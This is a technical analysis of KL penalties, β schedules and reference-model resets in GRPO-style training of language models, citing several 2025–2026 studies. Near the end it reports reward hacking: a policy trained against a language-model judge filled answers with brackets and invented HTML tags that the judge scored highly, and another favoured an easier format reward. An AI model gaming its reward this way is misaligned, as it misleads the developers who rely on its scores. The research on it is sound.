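Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *RETOOLSQL*, trained Gemma 4 models to answer questions by writing database queries, with tools for testing each draft. They set β to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and 0 after that. On their smaller model, they compared this schedule with β = 0 throughout. The schedule scored 2.09 points higher (32 of the 1,534 test questions) when the model always chose its most probable token, and 1.96 points higher with a majority vote over 16 answers.

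The schedule also reduced the loss of entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.20 with the schedule and to 0.10 without a penalty. Kakkar and colleagues report that the unpenalised run lost its entropy within 40 steps and its accuracy then stalled.

This is evidence for having some penalty early in training, but not for the schedule, because no run kept β at a constant positive value. The recursion also suggests that the effective reward weight had little to do with the gain. At η = 0.05, the weight at step 80 is 3.98 with the schedule and 4.00 without a penalty. Even if the policy learned 20 times as fast, the difference would be only 7%. The penalty may have acted mainly on tokens that had become rare, where k3, the usual KL estimate in GRPO code, has a very large gradient. That would keep entropy up without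 changing the reward's weight much. The gain could also be due to chance, since the comparison gives only one result per setting.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *KDRL*, did include constant values. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics with GRPO and a k2 penalty in the loss, but they measured the KL from a stronger 7-billion-parameter teacher, not from the starting checkpoint. Their penalty makes the model imitate the teacher. The schedule lowered β in a straight line from 0.005 to 0.001 over the first 80 of 280 steps. Average scores on six mathematics tests were:

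| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO without the teacher | 54.6 |
| Imitation without the reward | 56.1 |
| Both, β = 0.002 throughout | 56.8 |
| Both, β falling from 0.005 to 0.001 | 57.2 |

The schedule did better than the constant on five of the six tests and worse on the other. Xu and colleagues call the improvement modest. They also tried constant values of 0.005 and 0.001. With 0.005, answers grew quickly until many reached the length limit, and with 0.001, training made too little use of the teacher.

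The recursion needs one change to describe this setting, because the policy does not start at the reference. Write π_0 for the starting policy, π_T for the teacher, and d for the product of (1 − ηβ_s) over all the steps so far. The idealised policy is then

π_t(y) ∝ π_0(y)^d · π_T(y)^(1−d) · exp(λR(y))

Because d is a product, the order of the βs does not affect it or how much of the teacher the policy absorbs. The order affects only the reward's weight λ. For small steps, d depends almost entirely on the sum of the βs, which is 0.44 for the schedule and 0.56 for the constant 0.002. The two runs therefore differed in the total amount of imitation as well as its timing. A constant β of about 0.0016 would have matched the schedule's total, but Xu and colleagues did not test one. Some of the 0.4-point gain could come from the schedule's lower average β rather than its timing.

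### Tying β to the learning rate

*Dropout-GRPO* (Jung, 2026), a method for training models that do their intermediate reasoning in hidden states instead of words, lowers β in proportion to the learning rate. After a warm-up, the learning rate falls along a cosine curve towards zero, and β falls with it from 0.005. Jung argues that with a fixed β the training dynamics slowly worsen as the learning rate falls, because the penalty's pull towards the reference adds up in the same direction over the steps until it cancels the reward and the policy stops moving.

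The recursion supports only part of this argument. The learning rate multiplies both the reward and the penalty, so they balance at w/β whatever its value. A falling learning rate slows the approach to that point without strengthening the penalty. The worsening dynamic Jung describes is the normal approach to the tilted optimum and would also happen at a constant learning rate.

Jung is right that lowering β moves the balance point outward. The balance point goes to infinity as β goes to zero, but the policy cannot reach it because its steps shrink at the same rate. Over 1,000 steps on a cosine learning rate schedule with a peak η of 0.05 and a starting β of 0.1, the effective weight ends at 9.2 with a constant β, 13.5 with β tied to the learning rate, and 25 with no penalty. With Jung's starting β of 0.005, it ends at 23.5 with a constant β and 24.1 with β tied to the learning rate, so tying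 them would make little difference.

Jung also makes a larger change, replacing the reference model every 500 steps during the 3,000-step run. The trained model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 27.29% to 29.01%, but the comparisons vary the source of randomness and the baseline, so they cannot show what either change to the penalty contributed.

### How a reference reset changes the weights

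When a developer replaces the reference model with the current policy, the policy does not change, but the log ratio between the two becomes zero. The penalty temporarily disappears, so the reward again moves the policy at full strength. The policy then builds up a new effective weight relative to the new reference, in addition to the weight that reference already contains.

If every round of training reaches its optimum, the exponential factors multiply:

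π_1 ∝ π_ref · exp(R/β)

π_2 ∝ π_1 · exp(R/β) = π_ref · exp(2R/β)

π_k ∝ π_ref · exp(kR/β)

After k rounds of training with reference resets, the policy is proportional to the first reference multiplied by exp(kr/β), where r is the reward. Suppose the first reference gives two responses equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 0.25. The odds of the better response are then 55 to 1 after one round, about 3,000 to 1 after two and 163,000 to 1 after three. The configuration file shows β = 0.25 throughout, although the effective coefficient relative to the first reference has fallen to β/k.

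Most rounds stop before they converge, and then the interval between resets matters as much as β. With η = 0.05, β = 0.1 and a nominal weight of 1, the effective weight relative to the starting model after 1,000 steps is:

| Reference replaced | Effective weight |
|---|---|
| Never | 9.9 |
| Every 500 steps | 18.4 |
| Every 200 steps | 31.7 |
| Every 100 steps | 39.4 |
| Every step | 50 |

The last row corresponds to training without a penalty. Shortening the interval therefore weakens the long-run penalty even if β stays the same. The ratio between two reward terms doesn't change as long as their nominal weights are constant, because every round adds to both in the same proportion.

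Resets also make past rewards permanent. In the earlier example, the effective weight of a deleted format bonus fades from 6.3 to 2.3 in 200 steps. If the designer resets the reference when deleting the bonus, the bonus becomes part of the new reference, so the penalty keeps the policy near the format instead of pulling it away, and the weight stays at 6.3.

After a reference reset, the logged KL no longer measures the policy's distance from the starting model. With a normally distributed reward, five rounds that each end 2 nats from their own reference leave the policy 50 nats from the starting model, although the logged KL never exceeds 2. To monitor the total distance, a developer has to keep a copy of the first reference and measure the KL from it separately.

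A reference can also follow the policy gradually. Huang and colleagues mention EMA Policy Gradient, in which the reference is a moving average of the policy's parameters. As an approximation, suppose the reference closes 1% of its log-probability gap with the policy at each step. With the same η and β, the gap settles at an effective weight of 3.3. The policy's total weight then keeps growing indefinitely by 0.033 per step, two-thirds of the rate without a penalty.

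*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) periodically updates its reference to the latest policy. The stated reason is that training long reasoning takes thousands of steps, during which the policy can move far from its first reference. The updates are meant to balance exploration against stability. ProRL (2025), a method for long training runs on reasoning tasks, resets the reference when the reward stops rising. It does this to keep the KL term from dominating the reward, according to Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. That concern fits the recursion, in which the penalty cancels the reward near the tilted optimum.

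Elastic Reset, an older method with a similar name, works in the opposite direction by periodically moving the policy back towards its starting point. It replaces the policy with a moving average of its earlier parameters and restarts that average from the initial model. Each reset reduces the accumulated weights.

### Resets on a summarisation task

Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on summaries of Reddit posts. As in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a large "gold" reward model supplied the labels for a smaller training reward model and judged the results. The policies trained with Dr. GRPO, and the developers tuned β separately for runs with and without resets. For the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, they tried values from 0.03 to 0.08 without resets and from 0.2 to 0.4 with a reset every 200 steps. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the gold model preferred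 the policy's summary to a human-written one:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Reference resets gave large gains in three of the four models and none in the fourth. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with resets did better than the 2.8-billion-parameter one without them.

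Given the formula for k rounds, resets may help simply because they raise the effective reward weight, and the runs without them had too strong a penalty. Ackermann and colleagues first tested this by lowering the constant β, but no value reached the combination of gold score and KL that resets did. A run with resets at β = 0.3 and one without them at 0.06 had similar training reward model scores by step 1,200, but the run with resets had a much higher gold score. They then kept the original reference and used β/i in round i, which gives the same optimum as resets in every round. This schedule was clearly better than a constant β but still worse than resets.

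The schedule is not an exact match for resets unless every round converges. With η = 0.05 and five rounds of 200 steps, the recursion gives these effective weights:

| Method | Effective weight after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| β = 0.3 with resets | 15.9 |
| β = 0.06 throughout, no resets | 15.8 |
| β = 0.3/i in round i, no resets | 13.6 |

The schedule lags because each lower β takes longer to have its full effect. But this lag cannot explain the results, since the constant β did worse than the schedule even though it gives a higher weight, almost the same as resets give.

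Both methods also accumulate about the same amount of sampling noise. If each step adds an independent error of size σ to the log ratio, the accumulated error is about 12.9σ with either the resets or the constant β of 0.06. The larger β removes noise faster within a round, but each reset makes the remaining noise permanent, and the two effects cancel.

However, these runs used the TRL library's standard penalty, which for GRPO is k3 in the loss. The rule that k rounds at β equal one round at β/k holds for the true KL gradient but not for k3. For two equally likely responses with rewards of 1 and 0, the reciprocal formula for k3 gives an effective weight of 7.9 after five converged rounds at β = 0.3, but only 3.5 after one round at 0.06. The tilted optimum gives 16.7 in both cases. The lower constant β may therefore have been a weaker substitute for resets than the theory implies, although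 the similar scores from the training reward model suggest that the difference was small. Repeating the comparison with k1 in the reward would settle this.

### The flatness explanation

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains to where in parameter space each round ends. The gradient norm jumps after each reset, while the reward is rising quickly, and falls only after the reward has levelled off. As it falls, so do the reward lost when they randomly perturb the policy's parameters and the reward model's error on the policy's own responses. The next round therefore starts in a region where the reward model is more reliable, and the penalty keeps the policy near that region. A schedule that lowers β still pulls the policy towards the original model rather than towards that region.

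Their theory is that a small gradient favours flat maxima, where small changes to the parameters hardly change the reward. At these maxima, similar responses rarely receive very different rewards. If true quality changes smoothly between similar responses, large gaps in their rewards must be reward model errors, so flat maxima have fewer errors. The proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which language models do not have, and it does not rule out a reward that is flat but wrong.

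The results with different reset intervals fit this account. In runs of 1,500 steps, longer intervals gave a better trade-off between gold score and KL, up to the longest tested, 400 steps. If resets helped only by raising the effective weight, shorter intervals would have worked equally well. The same team also applied resets to DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs, and win rates changed by less than two points in either direction. The team suggests this is because DPO has no separate reward model whose errors a flatter maximum could avoid.

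The gains did not carry over reliably to general instructions. On the AlpacaFarm dataset, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, the Qwen 2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters won 17.4% of comparisons when trained with resets and 16.9% when trained with an ordinary penalty. The 3-billion-parameter model won 49.2% with resets and 52.8% with the penalty. At 1.5 billion parameters, resets did better in only one of three repetitions of the whole pipeline, the one with the most accurate reward model. These runs lasted at most 500 or 1,000 steps and stopped early when the win rate peaked, which left time for few resets.

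### A penalty on the gradient and a format reward

If flatness is what helps, a developer can train for it directly. Ackermann and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with gradient regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the policy gradient. On AlpacaFarm, gradient regularisation won 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% of comparisons at the three model sizes, more than resets or a KL penalty at every size.

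They also tested it on grade-school mathematics with separate rewards for correctness and format. This experiment compared gradient regularisation with a KL penalty and with no penalty, and it did not include resets. The 0.5-billion-parameter model reached these accuracies, averaged over three seeds:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% |
| No penalty | 52.1% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 44.2% |
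| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% |

Without a penalty, the policy concentrated on the easier format reward. With gradient regularisation, it followed the format slightly less closely but answered more questions correctly.

The nominal weights probably contributed to this, since correctness was worth up to 2 points and the four format checks together up to 3. A KL penalty cannot correct that balance, because a larger β lowers the effective weights of correctness and format by the same factor. Gradient regularisation can, because it acts through the gradients the rewards produce rather than through one shared coefficient. However, the developers did not tune β for this task or try the simplest remedy, a lower nominal weight on format.

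### When the penalty is zero

With β = 0, the effective weight after T equal steps is ηwT, and the policy is the tilted optimum for a coefficient of 1/(ηT). With η = 0.05, stopping after 200 steps gives the same idealised policy as converging at β = 0.1, and stopping after 1,000 steps gives the same one as converging at β = 0.02. Doubling the length of a run therefore has the same effect as halving β, even though no penalty setting has changed.

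If the learning rate falls during training, the sum of the step sizes determines the weight. The step sizes in the 1,000-step cosine schedule described earlier add up to 25, so the run ends at the weight that a constant learning rate would reach after 500 steps. Extending such a run from 1,000 to 2,000 steps also stretches the schedule, which doubles the sum.

A minor reward is more dangerous without a KL penalty, because it can keep rising after the main reward has stopped having an effect. For example, if a style score has a standard deviation of 0.1 under the reference policy and a nominal weight of 1, its average can never rise by more than one standard deviation with β = 0.1. Without a penalty, the average rises by five standard deviations after 1,000 steps and ten after 2,000, long after nearly every answer is correct.

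Under ordinary gradient training, the weight on a pass/fail reward grows much more slowly than this. *Rate or Fate?* shows that the ordinary gradient has an extra factor, absent from the idealised update, that shrinks as the policy becomes certain. In the two-response example with η = 0.05, the idealised weight doubles from 50 to 100 between steps 1,000 and 2,000, while the weight under the ordinary gradient rises only from 4.5 to 5.2. The stopping step therefore matters much less for a correctness reward than for one that doesn't saturate.

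Further training can still do harm through parameters that questions share. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics without a penalty, using a rule that checked each answer and a smaller reward for structured working. They grouped the test questions by how often the base model solved similar ones:

| Base model's accuracy | Start | Step 250 | Step 1,000 |
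|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 11.7% | 15.2% | 14.3% |
| 20–40% | 31.9% | 39.0% | 37.6% |
| 40–60% | 49.1% | 57.7% | 56.2% |
| 60–80% | 68.0% | 76.2% | 73.9% |
| Over 80% | 83.0% | 87.0% | 87.9% |

After step 250, only the easiest group improved, and the model was better at step 250 than at step 1,000. With gradient regularisation, every group was more accurate at step 1,000 than at step 250.

Removing the penalty is much riskier when the policy can exploit the reward. The same team replaced the rule with a language-model judge that scored answers to grade-school mathematics problems, and gave it the correct answers. Without a penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. It reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. In similar runs with the smaller model, the policy learned to fill its answers with brackets and invented HTML tags,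 which the judge scored highly.

### Recipes without a reference model

Developers mostly drop the KL penalty when a program checks the answers. Huang and colleagues name DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero as successful reasoning recipes that omit it. Ackermann and colleagues also list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, two open models from 2025, and note that Kimi K2, also from 2025, kept the penalty for stability.

Developers may remove the KL penalty to save memory. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for advanced science and mathematics questions, was trained without a reference model because its developers' two H100 processors did not have enough memory for a second model. Its reward multiplies the accuracy and format scores instead of adding them. When both scores are pass/fail, a well-formatted wrong answer earns nothing. Format therefore affects the reward only when the answer is correct, so the two scores do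 not have separate effective weights.

A formula in a paper does not always show whether a run used a penalty. *DeepTool* (2026) includes a k3 penalty in its training objective, but its table of settings lists a KL coefficient of 0.0 for up to 1,000 steps.

### Limits on drift from the sampling policy

Runs without a reference model usually still limit how far the policy moves from the one that generated its training responses, most often by clipping. Kakkar and colleagues rely on clipping and reward design after step 80, and let a token's probability rise by up to 28% or fall by up to 20% in one update. But they make only one update per batch, then send the new parameters to the software that generates responses. Each batch therefore comes from the same policy that is being updated, so the ratio between the two policies' token probabilities is 1 and clipping should have no effect, apart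 from small numerical differences between the training and generation software. After step 80, little in their method limits how far the policy moves from the starting model overall.

The GRPO baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses an explicit KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04. GRPO recipes often use a coefficient of this size with a fixed reference, but this baseline measures the KL from the policy that generated the batch. Without the penalty, GRPO collapsed on tasks that give a reward only at the end, and its error rose during training. Limiting drift can therefore be essential for stability when a run makes several updates per batch.

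Such a penalty still does not define a tilted optimum. One exact step with a coefficient of 1/η towards the previous policy gives

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(ηR(y))

and the next step starts from π_{t+1}, with no penalty left over from the first. The only policies that the update leaves unchanged are those whose responses to a prompt all have the same reward. A larger coefficient makes each step smaller, so the policy takes longer to reach a given effective weight, but no coefficient gives it a finite weight at which to settle.

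Masking also makes the result depend on the history of the run. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) generates a large batch and splits it over several updates. It drops responses with negative advantages if the current policy has moved too far from the sampling policy on them, and reports that this stabilises some otherwise unstable runs. Suppose a group of four responses has advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the mask removes one of the negative responses. The remaining advantages add up to +1 instead of zero, so the update tends to raise the probability of the sampled responses as a group. This pulls the policy back towards the sampling policy, in addition to favouring the better answers. How often the mask removes responses depends on the batch size, the learning rate and the delay between sampling and training, so two runs with identical rewards can accumulate different effective weights over the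 same number of steps.
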